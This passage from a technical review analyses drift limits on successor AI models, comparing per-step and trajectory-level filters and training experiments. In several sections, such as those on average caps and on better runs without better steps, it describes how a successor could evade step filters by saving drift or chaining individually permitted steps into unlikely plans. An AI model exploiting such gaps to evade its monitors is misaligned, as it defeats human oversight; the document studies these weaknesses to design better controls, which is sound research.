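The guarantee holds if and only if the two models are within the limit in every situation they can reach, in which case the filter removes nothing. Otherwise, even a very low rejection rate doesn't show that the loss is small, since the few rejected answers may be the ones that matter most. The rejection rate is still useful as a warning, and the paper recommends keeping acceptance above 70%. Filtering an agent's runs for safety would raise a similar problem. A thousand accepted runs are evidence that the successor usually stays within the limit, but they don't establish that it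 always will.

Long answers also have more chances to fail. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, 66% of answers with 4,096 tokens pass, but only 2% of those with 40,000. Li and colleagues offer variants that average over the answer to remove this bias, but these give a weaker guarantee.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2025, an American school competition. Clipping made training less stable than simple reweighting did. Masking kept it stable, whether the filter used the worst token (with a threshold of 0.05) or the average over the answer (0.001). When they doubled both thresholds, neither filter worked alone, but using both did. This fits the proposition about totals and worst steps, since one filter catches outliers and the other limits accumulated drift. But 0.05 is 500 times the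 value in their worked example, so the theorems provide no guarantee for these runs.

In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also filter whole answers, using average drift. With this filter, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model remained stable for 6,000 updates. Without it, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates, and when they ignored single tokens instead, training collapsed near update 1,200, so a short test would have missed both failures.

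### A budget for every prefix

Discarding a long answer because of one token wastes a lot of data. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) returns to judging tokens one at a time, but makes each judgment depend on what came earlier in the sequence. Its method, CPPO, measures the drift $D_t$ at a token as the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any event at that step, and adds two rules to an ordinary per-step limit.

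A *position-weighted threshold* allows less drift at early tokens, because a change near the start of an answer affects everything after it. It requires $w_t D_t \le \delta$, where $D_t$ is the drift at token $t$ and the weight $w_t$ falls steadily from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last. With $\delta = 0.15$, the first token may drift by up to 0.15 and the last by up to about 0.19.

The other rule is a *cumulative prefix budget*. A prefix is the answer up to some point, and the weighted average drift over every prefix must stay near or below a cap $\delta_b$, for example 0.015. If $S_{t-1}$ is the weighted drift so far and $W_{t-1}$ the sum of the weights so far, the two rules combine into

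$$w_t D_t \;\le\; \min\{\,\delta,\;\; \delta + \delta_b W_{t-1} - S_{t-1}\,\}.$$

Suppose, ignoring the weights, that the first token drifts by 0.12. The second may then drift by only $0.15 + 0.015 - 0.12 = 0.045$. If the second and later tokens don't drift, the allowance recovers by 0.015 per token and is back at 0.15 by the ninth. When a token breaks the rule, the trainer ignores any update that would push its probability further away but accepts updates that bring it back.

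Mao and colleagues prove that if the weighted step limits and the average caps hold throughout, the error in the estimated improvement is at most

$$2\,\xi\, T(T-1)\,\bar{\ell}\,\delta_b,$$

where $\xi$ is the largest possible reward, positive or negative, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the loosest step limit at any position. A uniform step limit alone gives $2\xi T(T-1)\delta^2$. If both methods use the same step limit, the bound shrinks by the factor $\delta_b/\delta$, here to a tenth. With the looser limits for late tokens it shrinks to an eighth. The gain comes from checking every prefix, which prevents the early tokens from all drifting as far as the step limit permits. If the cap applied only to the average over the finished answer, the bound would be almost twice as large.

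For 8,000 tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound falls to about an eighth of its size, from about 2.9 million to 360,000. This is still too large to be useful, because the true change can be at most 2. A sharper version in the paper's appendix grows only in proportion to length and comes to about 480. The theorem also assumes that the two models stay within the limits, while CPPO only ignores some of the updates that would break them. Li and colleagues' objection to ignoring single tokens seems to apply here too.

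### Average caps and total caps

The step filter kept no running total. The prefix budget takes account of history, but it caps an average, so the total drift can still grow with length. With $\delta_b = 0.015$, an answer of 8,000 tokens may accumulate a weighted drift of about 108, and one of 16,000 tokens about 216. A fixed budget for the episode would set the same limit on total drift for both.

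An average cap also lets a model save unused drift for later. If it matches the older copy exactly for 1,000 tokens, it may then drift by the full 0.15 on each of the next 112 tokens before reaching the cap. An agent that did routine work all morning could therefore behave much less like the older copy in the afternoon. This matters little in training, where the timing of the drift makes no difference, but much more when a short sequence of payments can do the damage.

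Hu and colleagues use the mean rather than the total because the total depends on length, so no single threshold on it would suit both short and long answers. *TeamTR* (2026), which is about training several models to work together, relates limits on the average to limits on the sum. It assumes that messages have a maximum length, which is not true of an agent with no limit on how long it runs.

A compromise between the two is to let the allowed total grow with the square root of the length. Rounding errors go in both directions and partly cancel, so their total typically grows at that rate, while a consistent shift in one direction grows in proportion to the length. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) tightens its limit on the average in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so the total it allows grows with $\sqrt{t}$. Hao and colleagues also use a square-root allowance. The table compares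 three caps on a trajectory's log-likelihood ratio, each set to 1 nat at 100 tokens.

| Type of cap | Allowance at 100 tokens | Allowance at 10,000 tokens | Most that a plan's probability can grow at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | 1 nat | 1 nat | 2.7 times |
| Square root of length | 1 nat | 10 nats | 22,000 times |
| Average per token | 1 nat | 100 nats | about $10^{43}$ times |

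A square-root cap might suit a safety filter that has to tolerate noise. Hao and colleagues' upper allowance is $0.05\sqrt{n}$ nats after $n$ tokens, so a steady deviation of 0.01 nats per token would exceed it after 25 tokens. But they use the cap to limit a correction during training rather than to stop a run, and the two copies they compare have the same weights. A successor differs from its predecessor by much more than rounding, so the allowance would have to be wider, and the successor could exploit that by spreading its deviation over many tokens.

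### How the limits performed in training

Mao and colleagues compared CPPO with six other methods on four Qwen3 models, training on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Answers were limited to 8,000 tokens, or 16,000 for the largest model. Scores are the percentage of correct answers on the 2024 to 2026 AIME competitions, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. GRPO, a standard method, uses clipping, and DPPO applies the same step limit at every position.

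| Model | GRPO | DPPO | Masking by worst token | Masking by average | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 27.91 | 28.19 | 25.21 | 26.87 | 31.88 |
| 1.7B-Base | 8.89 | 10.90 | 9.72 | 11.70 | 12.78 |
| 8B-Base | 23.96 | 28.89 | 26.73 | 27.98 | 31.11 |
| 30B-A3B-Base | 38.19 | 49.23 | 20.27 | 48.96 | 54.79 |

CPPO also beat the two methods not in the table, one of which, CISPO, collapsed on the largest model. The comparison with DPPO is the most informative, because the two methods share a measure of drift and a basic threshold. CPPO's lead over DPPO ranged from 1.88 to 5.56 points and was widest on the largest model, which also had the longest answers. On the 1.7B model, the position weights and the prefix budget each helped on their own, and shuffling the weights among positions made the results worse.

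The poor results for masking by the worst token conflict with Li and colleagues' own experiment. Length may be part of the reason, since a 16,000-token answer has many chances to fail. The thresholds may matter too, because Mao and colleagues took them from the original paper but chose CPPO's budget for their own models. They also report each method's best score during training, measured on the competition problems themselves, which inflates every method's score. The smallest lead over a runner-up, 0.91 points, is less than one problem out of 90.

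Results for multi-turn agents are more mixed. Hao and colleagues trained agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. When the researchers had matched the two copies' numerical precision as closely as they could, the agents succeeded on 90.4% of tasks. Two methods that corrected only the current token raised this to 90.6% and 92.7%, and the researchers' own method, which corrects for the whole history, raised it to 96.4%. But when they applied the history correction without their scheme for distributing it among actions, success ended at 37.3%.

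These experiments show that a system can track accumulated drift with little computation, and that limits on steps and on sequences have different effects in practice. But a higher score in competition mathematics doesn't show that harmful plans became rarer. The drift came from rounding, outdated copies and ordinary learning, not from a model that benefited from evading the limit. Some of the design choices would also be unsuitable for a safety limit. For the three base models, CPPO sets each answer's budget from that answer's own drift, up to twice the minimum, so that early exploration can continue. Under the same rule, a successor would get a larger budget by drifting further from its predecessor.

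The reference model also changes during training, because each limit compares the updated model with the copy that wrote the latest batch of answers. Mao and colleagues use no penalty for distance from the original model. Suppose a model takes option B at one step with probability 0.1, and each update raises the odds of B by 1%. No update causes a divergence of more than about 0.00001 nats at that step, well within even the strict limit of 0.0001, but after 1,000 updates the model takes B 99.96% of the time. To limit a successor to what its predecessor would do, a developer has to keep the predecessor unchanged and compare each updated version of the successor with it.

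## Experiments that score an agent's steps and trajectories under its base model

Small differences at each step can add up to a large difference over a sequence, but the theorems don't establish whether this happens in a trained agent. Zhu and colleagues measured this by comparing a trained agent, the successor here, with the same network before training, which they call the base model. The base model stands in for the predecessor. They calculated how probable the agent's individual actions are under the base model, and how far training had shifted the probability of its whole trajectories.

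### Training and scoring the agents

The main experiments run Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on five kinds of task. In FrozenLake, the agent must reach a goal in a grid world. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees the results of automatic tests, and revises. It calls software tools in BFCL, queries databases in InterCode-SQL, and carries out command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. The turn limit is 10 for DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL, 24 for BFCL, 50 for Terminal-Bench, and 70 for FrozenLake.

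For most results they trained with GRPO, sampling 16 runs of each task and reinforcing those that scored above the group's average. The reward depended only on whether the run succeeded, so it did not favour one kind of step over another.

To compare likelihoods, they collected Terminal-Bench runs from both models and scored each run under both, with the histories held fixed. They computed the surprisal of every action under the base model and the log-likelihood ratio of the run so far, summed turn by turn. They do not name the model behind these figures, but the neighbouring experiments use Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO.

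### Similar actions, very different trajectories

The trained agent's actions had a mean surprisal of 12.20 nats under the base model, compared with 10.25 for the base model's own actions, and the two distributions overlapped substantially. But by the end of a successful run, the trained agent's log-likelihood ratio had reached about 228 nats, compared with 26 for successful runs by the base model. A run with a ratio of 228 nats is about $10^{99}$ times as probable under the trained model as under the base model.

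Zhu and colleagues call the action scores "per-token", but their formula sums over all the tokens in an action, and the scores are plausible only as sums. If the base model's own tokens had averaged 10.25 nats each, it would have been as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 28,000 equally likely ones, and it could hardly have written a working command. A total of 10.25 nats is reasonable for a whole command because there are many ways to write one.

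A filter on whole actions that was loose enough to allow the base model's ordinary commands would therefore probably have allowed most of the trained agent's commands too. Zhu and colleagues did not run such a filter, and we can't tell from the two means how many actions would fail at a given threshold.

The KL penalty in training did little to prevent the shift. Its strength was 0.001, a hundredth of the value in Ziegler and colleagues' example. By their formula, even a ratio of 228 nats would reduce a run's reward by only 0.23 points, while success added 1 point.

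The difference in mean surprisal is 1.95 nats per action, so under the base model a typical action by the trained agent is about one-seventh as probable as one of the base model's own. The table shows this difference summed over a run. Its last column gives the most that the actions could contribute to the log-likelihood ratio if each had a surprisal of 12.20 nats under the base model, which happens when the trained model is certain to take each action.

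| Turns | Sum of the 1.95-nat gaps | As a factor in probability | Most that actions could add to the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.5 nats | $3 \times 10^{8}$ | 122 nats |
| 30 | 58.5 nats | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 366 nats |
| 50 | 97.5 nats | $2 \times 10^{42}$ | 610 nats |

Even at the 50-turn limit, the gaps add up to less than half of the 202 nats that separate the two models' successful runs. But a gap in surprisal is not a divergence. *mini-psych-agent* (2026), which scores agents' decisions under a model of human choices, separates the two. If $H$ is the average surprisal of a model's actions under that model itself, then the average surprisal of the trained agent's actions under the base model is

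$$H_{\text{trained}} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trained} \,\|\, \text{base}).$$

If a trained agent has become more predictable, its $H$ is lower, which can hide a large divergence, as it did in the task with 50 switches. Actions alone could therefore account for all 228 nats in as few as 19 turns, or for only a small part of them.

### What the 228 nats may contain

Unlike the action score, the log-likelihood ratio includes the model's reasoning, which usually takes many more tokens than a command. In a run with 20,000 reasoning tokens, an average difference of 0.01 nats per token would add 200 nats to the ratio. That difference might come only from a new habit, such as starting sentences with "Next", while the trained agent's plans stay the same. A ratio for the action tokens alone would help separate changes in behaviour from changes in writing style, but Zhu and colleagues do not report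 one.

Formatting could account for another part. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained agents on simulated household tasks and online shopping, and found that the share of correctly formatted actions rose sharply at the start of training. A base model that often gets the format wrong assigns a low probability to the right one, so every correctly formatted turn would add to the ratio even if the agent did nothing new. Later in training, the variety of the agents' output rose and fell in cycles, and the probability they gave to their own valid runs declined. The ratio may therefore depend a good deal on when in training it is measured.

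Run length seems to explain little of the difference in ratio. Zhu and colleagues paired runs of the same task whose token counts differed by no more than 10%. The trained agent's ratio was still higher, by an average of 185.9 nats across 193 pairs from Terminal-Bench and 805.8 nats across 283 pairs from BFCL, and both 95% confidence intervals lay above zero. The BFCL runs had at most 24 turns, so the average difference there was more than 33 nats per turn, which seems a lot for short tool calls alone.

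Averaged over everything the base model does, the log ratio cannot be above zero, because no other model can give those runs a higher average log-probability than the base model does. The figure of 26 nats for the base model's own runs can be above zero because it covers only successful runs, the kind that training made more probable. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes a model pick its likely tokens even more often. Suppose the base model gives two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. When the base model samples normally, the average log ratio is −0.04 nats. At a temperature of 0.6, it picks the first option 91% of the time, and the average becomes +0.04 nats if the scores still use the original probabilities.

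Selection and temperature also affect the 228-nat figure, so it is not strictly a KL divergence, and a developer could not use it to set a KL budget for such an agent.

These uncertainties concern how much of the shift matters for safety. The shift itself is large, and it shows that a model can take actions of ordinary probability and still produce trajectories that its base model would hardly ever produce word for word. Whether such a trajectory is a compositional escape depends on its result, not just on how unusual its wording is, so one also has to look at how often each model succeeds.

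### Success over many attempts

Zhu and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds, for $k$ up to 128. The trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as $k$ grew, in all the main tasks and on Terminal-Bench. The same happened with two other training methods, GiGPO and PPO, and with models outside the Qwen3 family. On single-answer problems, by contrast, earlier work had found that trained models solved no more than their base models could with enough attempts. Zhai and colleagues, who introduced the version of pass@k that also varies the number of turns, had already reported that agents can exceed this limit.

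The differences in success are far smaller than a factor of $10^{99}$. With eight attempts at each programming task, the 4-billion-parameter base model solved 48.3% and the GRPO agent 59.0%. Many of the trained agent's successes are therefore probably new routes to results that the base model also reaches. The remaining tasks are more interesting for a safety limit, but 128 attempts are too few to measure how rare success on them is. A base model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has only a 12% chance of succeeding at all in 128.

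### Better runs without better steps

The trained agents also succeeded more often without choosing better actions at each step. Zhu and colleagues took equal numbers of situations from the trained and base models' runs, then sampled 16 next actions from each model in every situation. They scored FrozenLake moves by exact calculation and programs by the share of tests they passed. The trained model did better in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the programming ones, and its actions scored no higher on average than the base model's.

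The result was different after a mistake. The researchers created mistakes by making a random move away from the goal in FrozenLake, or by having a smaller model alter a program so that it passed fewer tests. The trained model then chose better in 65.7% of the FrozenLake cases and 67.3% of the programming cases. It also finished the task more often than the base model, in 51.3% of cases against 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% in programming. In 191 partial BFCL runs containing a faulty tool call, the trained model fixed the fault in its next action 41.4% of the time, against 27.2% for the base model.

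The trained model also made somewhat worse choices than the base model early in a run and better ones towards the end. A system that scored the quality of each step separately would have detected little of this advantage.

During training on the programming tasks, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097. FrozenLake showed a similar pattern. However, the researchers measured the step scores on a fixed set of 512 situations from the base model's runs, so the agent may still have improved in situations it had learned to reach.

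An agent that has learned to look for another way after a failed command might do the same after a step filter blocks an action, and assemble its plan from steps that pass. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, since their experiments didn't block any actions.

Training can improve single steps as well as whole runs. GiGPO, which also gives credit to individual steps, produced better single moves in FrozenLake, both in general and after errors. It didn't do so in the programming tasks, where exactly the same situation seldom recurs and it is harder to tell which step deserved credit.

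### Fewer turns, smaller advantage

If the advantage comes from long runs, shortening the runs should reduce it. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts. Both models were told how many turns they had left.

| Task | Base, quarter of the turns | GRPO, quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | GRPO, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
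| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

Training added between 3.8 and 12.5 percentage points when all turns were available, but nothing when only a quarter were. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model scored 4.8 points below its base model on DeepCoder-MT, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 11.3 points below. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but this cannot explain the programming and database results, because those tasks need only one correct submission.

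Step filters work better on short tasks, so a developer could crudely limit compositional escapes by allowing fewer turns between human checks. But these results suggest that such a cap would also remove most of what makes the successor useful, at least if its training had always allowed long runs.

Zhu and colleagues also trained agents with BudgetMix, which varies the turn limit between 10% and 100% of the maximum and gives no reward to runs that exceed it. When allowed a quarter of the maximum turns, the GRPO agent trained this way beat the base model by 4.1 to 7.3 points on all four tasks. With all the turns, it did at least as well as the ordinary agent. Its single steps did not get worse during training. A successor can evidently learn to be useful in short runs, where the probability of a plan can drift less from the predecessor's.

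### Which tokens training changes

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, studied a similar effect within single answers. They had two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B answer AIME competition problems, and compared each version's probabilities with the base model's at every token. One version, SimpleRL, stays fairly close to the base model. The other was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets a token's probability rise further in one update.

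They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that never exceeds 0.69 nats. It was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Where it was above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token had a probability below 0.01 under the base model at only about 5% of positions for DAPO and almost none for SimpleRL. That token was among the base model's top three at more than 80% of these positions for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL.

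A token filter with a threshold of 0.01 would therefore rarely reject a token. For DAPO, it would reject the trained model's first choice at no more than about 5% of 17% of all positions, which is less than 1%. This estimate excludes any rejections at positions where the two models barely differ.

A few of these ordinary-looking choices account for the improvement. Meng and colleagues let one model write and replaced its token with one drawn from the other model wherever the two diverged by more than a threshold. The table shows the results on AIME 2024. The counts exclude replacements that left the token unchanged.

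| Training | Main writer | Tokens replaced per answer | Accuracy without replacement | Accuracy with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Suppose training had raised the probability of each of the 38 tokens in the first row from 0.3 to 0.9. Each token would pass any sensible filter, but the exact answer would become $3^{38}$ (about $10^{18}$) times as probable.

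Letting the trained model write and the base model take over where the two disagree is very close to using a step filter with a fallback. This filter was strict, with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.06 nats in the table, and it removed the whole benefit of training. Accuracy fell gradually as the number of replacements rose, so a looser filter would presumably keep some of the benefit.

This kind of strictness doesn't give a strong guarantee on the whole sequence either. For a filter that uses KL divergence, Meng and colleagues prove a bound that counts only the steps left to the successor but still grows with length. With a limit of 0.05 nats per step and 1,000 such steps, the bound is 50 nats. They expect the actual total to be much smaller for a model and its trained version, because the two agree almost completely at most steps.

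They also caution that promotions of unlikely tokens, though rare, may have a disproportionate effect, since the stronger DAPO model makes more of them. One could test this by replacing only the tokens with a base probability below 0.01. If accuracy held up, a probability filter would barely reduce the successor's capability, but it would also barely limit the successor. If accuracy collapsed, the filter would limit the successor substantially despite blocking few tokens.

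### The same network, not an earlier generation

In all of these experiments, the two models are the same network before and after a round of training, so they have the same size, vocabulary and pre-training knowledge. A real predecessor would be older, usually smaller, and trained on different data. Many of the successor's ordinary steps might then be unlikely under the predecessor because the two models write commands differently or the successor uses a tool newer than the predecessor. If so, a step filter would stop more compositional escapes than Zhu and colleagues found, but also more ordinary work.

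Meng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate 42,000 answers from another source instead of rewarding its own. This changed the probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did, and more often favoured tokens that the base model had considered unlikely. The close agreement with the base model at each step therefore seems to come partly from reinforcement learning, which works with answers the model already produces. A model trained separately from its predecessor wouldn't have this reason to agree with it.

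No published experiment appears to have measured how probable a newer model's steps and whole trajectories as an agent are under a true earlier generation. The closest is *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), which had eight models carry out the same 988 household tasks in ALFWorld and scored each model's trajectories under every other model. It also had 100 open models score 500 trajectories written by two of them, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-E4B. Some of the 100 are probably older than those two, so scores for a newer model's trajectories under an older model may already exist. But the paper used its scores to find which models behave alike, not to check whether likely steps added up to unlikely plans.

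Running such a test on existing logs would take less compute than letting the successor act and scoring each new run. In their comparison of eight models, distances calculated from shared logs put the 28 pairs in nearly the same order as the directly measured KL divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But the better of their two methods overestimated the divergence by a median factor of 7.5, and the other by a factor of 74. Old logs could therefore show which of several candidate successors is closest to the predecessor, but they would be a poor basis for a KL budget in nats.

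*The One-Word Census* (2026) compares model generations, but only on one-word answers. Across 58 models from six developers, newer releases tended to give slightly more conventional answers than older ones, though the correlation was weak (−0.27) and there were exceptions, such as Anthropic's latest models. This gives no sign that single answers become stranger with each generation. However, the study measures conventionality across many models, not probability under a predecessor, and a one-word answer has no later steps to combine with.

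## Experiments on whether chained steps solve what the base model cannot

An agent can produce trajectories that its base model would almost never write, yet reach only results that the base model also reaches. Results matter most for a safety limit, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model reach results that its base model could not. Most of their evidence comes from problems that a model answers in a single turn, without tools.

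### The dispute over single answers

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after training that used an automatic check to reward correct answers. They measured pass@k with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved many more problems on a single attempt, but as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

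The same thing happened on the problems used for training. The table follows Qwen2.5-7B through one training run.

| Training steps | Solved on a single attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of 51 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's answers to 25 school-level mathematics problems that it seldom got right. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the problems, so the model's rare successes were mostly not lucky guesses.

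They concluded that this kind of training makes good answers more frequent without adding new ones. They also found that the trained model's answers had low *perplexity* (the exponential of the average surprisal per token) under the base model. But that test used only two problems, and an answer with low perplexity can still have a large total surprisal. For example, a 1,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.2 has a total surprisal of 182 nats. The pass@k results are better evidence because they show that the base model can reach the same answer by some route.

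Yue and colleagues' work was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and many later papers respond to it. Liu and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion in 2025 from ProRL, a method that trains for much longer. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) summarises their position as the view that prolonged training extends the range of problems a model can solve and keeps the trained model ahead.

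### Gains that the totals hide

The total number of problems a model solves can fall even when it solves new ones, if it loses more than it gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why losses are likely. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the success rate is probably near one in eight, and a model with that rate is practically certain to succeed within 256 attempts. More training on the problem can't improve its 256-attempt score, but it still narrows the model's answers to a few solutions.

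Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, single-attempt success on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more problems that it had solved no longer were. They then updated the model only on problems where all eight of its answers were wrong, so training could only discourage wrong answers. This raised the 256-attempt score above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

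*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also reports that, after training, more questions lose a verified success than gain one. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) attributes the conflicting findings partly to forgetting. Learning from hard problems can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but the model forgets some easy ones, and in subjects where it has trained too much these losses hide the gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends publishing how many problems the base model solved but the trained model no longer does. On the sceptical side, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the model's final output but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

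Yue and colleagues seem to be right that the range of problems a model can solve usually shrinks overall, but that doesn't show that the model gains no new ones. They themselves suggested that training over many turns, with feedback from an environment, might get past the limit.

### Counting searches as well as attempts

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested that suggestion on agents that look things up. Their measure, pass@(k,T), is pass@k with a limit of $T$ tool uses per attempt. If $c_T$ of $n$ recorded attempts at a problem succeeded, the estimate is

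$$\text{pass@}(k,T) = 1 - \binom{n-c_T}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all failures. With 2 successes in 64 attempts, the estimate for $k = 8$ is 0.24. Raising $k$ helps an unreliable model, while raising $T$ helps when a later search depends on an earlier result. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who the director is.

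The test set had 100 problems in each of three categories. The first was mathematics without a tool, as a control. The second was comparison questions, which need two facts that the agent can look up in either order. The third was bridge questions, like the one about the film director, where the second search depends on the first. For every search question, the agent had ten paragraphs to search, two of them relevant, and each search returned one paragraph.

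Two agents were trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 search questions. One learned to imitate a scripted expert solution to each question, while the other was trained with GRPO and rewarded only for a correct final answer. Each agent then made 64 attempts at every test problem, with up to five searches per attempt in the search categories.

| Category | Base | Imitation | RL | RL against base | Imitation against base |
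|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost | 5 gained, 0 lost |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost | 5 gained, 2 lost |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost | 3 gained, 7 lost |

With one attempt per bridge question, the RL agent solved 33.5% and the base model 36.3%. The RL agent overtook the base model at about four attempts and was four points ahead at 64, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had seen. It also solved nine bridge questions that the imitation-trained agent missed, while the opposite happened on only one. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL extends what an agent can do on tasks that require dependent steps, and that imitation reduces it.

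### Which claims the counts support

The counts are small enough for an exact sign test. It gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if each problem that only one of the two models solved was equally likely to favour either. For the RL agent's 5 against 1 over the base model, that chance is 0.22, so the lead could easily be luck. For the imitation agent's 3 against 7 with the base model, it is 0.34, so that deficit could easily be luck too. For the RL agent's 9 against 1 over the imitation agent, it is 0.02. The data therefore support the claim that this RL agent solved more bridge questions than this imitation agent, but they don't establish that it solved more than its base model.

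The counts also don't show that the gain is specific to dependent searches, since the split on comparison questions was the same, 5 to 1. Combining the two search categories gives 10 to 2, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance with probability 0.04. This is some evidence that training extended the range of search questions the agent can solve in general, but it is weaker than the 0.04 suggests because nobody planned to combine the categories before seeing the results.

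As a different check, Zhai and colleagues used the observed success rates to redraw the 64 attempts for each problem many times, and found that RL gained between 2 and 8 bridge questions and lost between 1 and 5. They argue that the result is not sampling noise because the range for gains stays well above zero. But a problem with no recorded success stays unsolved in every redraw, so the method will almost always find gains. It also finds 1 to 6 gains in mathematics, where they report no effect.

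The sign test accounts for chance variation in the problems but not in the training, and there was only one full run of each kind. Over the last 150 updates of training, the number of bridge questions the RL agent solved went from 78 to 81, a change almost as large as its final lead over the base model.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the 9-to-1 result to the learning signal, because both agents trained on the same questions. But the imitation agent trained for 12 minutes on one templated solution to each question, while the RL agent trained for 55 hours on 16,000 of its own attempts. Better or more varied demonstrations might have closed the gap. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a much stronger model's answers solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so imitation doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

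Zhai and colleagues' results also raise doubts about how much chaining the bridge questions require. With only one search allowed, which rules out chaining searches, the base model still solved 67 of the 100 questions within 64 attempts, perhaps because it already knew or guessed one of the two facts. The RL agent solved 71, the same four-point lead it had with five searches. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the trained agents' lead depended on having enough turns.

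### What "cannot" means after 64 attempts

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's range as every problem it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this would give almost every agent the same range. A language model gives every token some probability, unless the software removes the unlikely ones, so it would eventually write any answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. In practice, "cannot" means the model did not succeed in the attempts it was given.

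| True chance of success per attempt | No success in 64 | No success in 256 | No success in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1% | 53% | 8% | about 0 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 77% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A problem that the base model solves once in a hundred attempts is thus more likely than not to be counted as one it cannot solve. Even after 64 failures, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 4.6%. Two identical models would also appear to differ. If both had a 1% success rate on each of 20 problems, we would expect each model to solve about five that the other missed in 64 attempts. The three mathematics problems gained and three lost look like this kind of chance difference.

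The base model can also score zero on a question because of habit rather than inability. When the agents had to answer comparison questions without searching, the base model solved only 6 of 100 in 64 attempts, while the imitation agent solved 67. Many such questions ask which of two named things is older or larger, so repeated guessing should get most of them right. The base model probably kept trying to search or didn't give a short answer in the required form.

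The useful measure for a limit based on the predecessor is how much more often the successor reaches a result. Suppose the base model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts and the trained agent in 5%. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 6% to 96%, so the problem would usually count as newly solvable, although the success rate per attempt rose by a factor of 50. A density-ratio cap of 10 would have held the trained agent to 1%. Applying such a cap to a rare result requires an estimate of the predecessor's success rate, and 64 failed attempts give only an upper limit on that rate.

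### Old steps in new combinations

Zhai and colleagues explain the RL agent's gains as *reweighting*. Training makes the agent favour strategies the base model already had, especially those that more often lead to a correct answer. This explanation fits poorly with their claim that the base model could not solve the new problems in any number of attempts, since a strategy the base model sometimes uses would sometimes work. The two are consistent if "cannot" means "almost never does".

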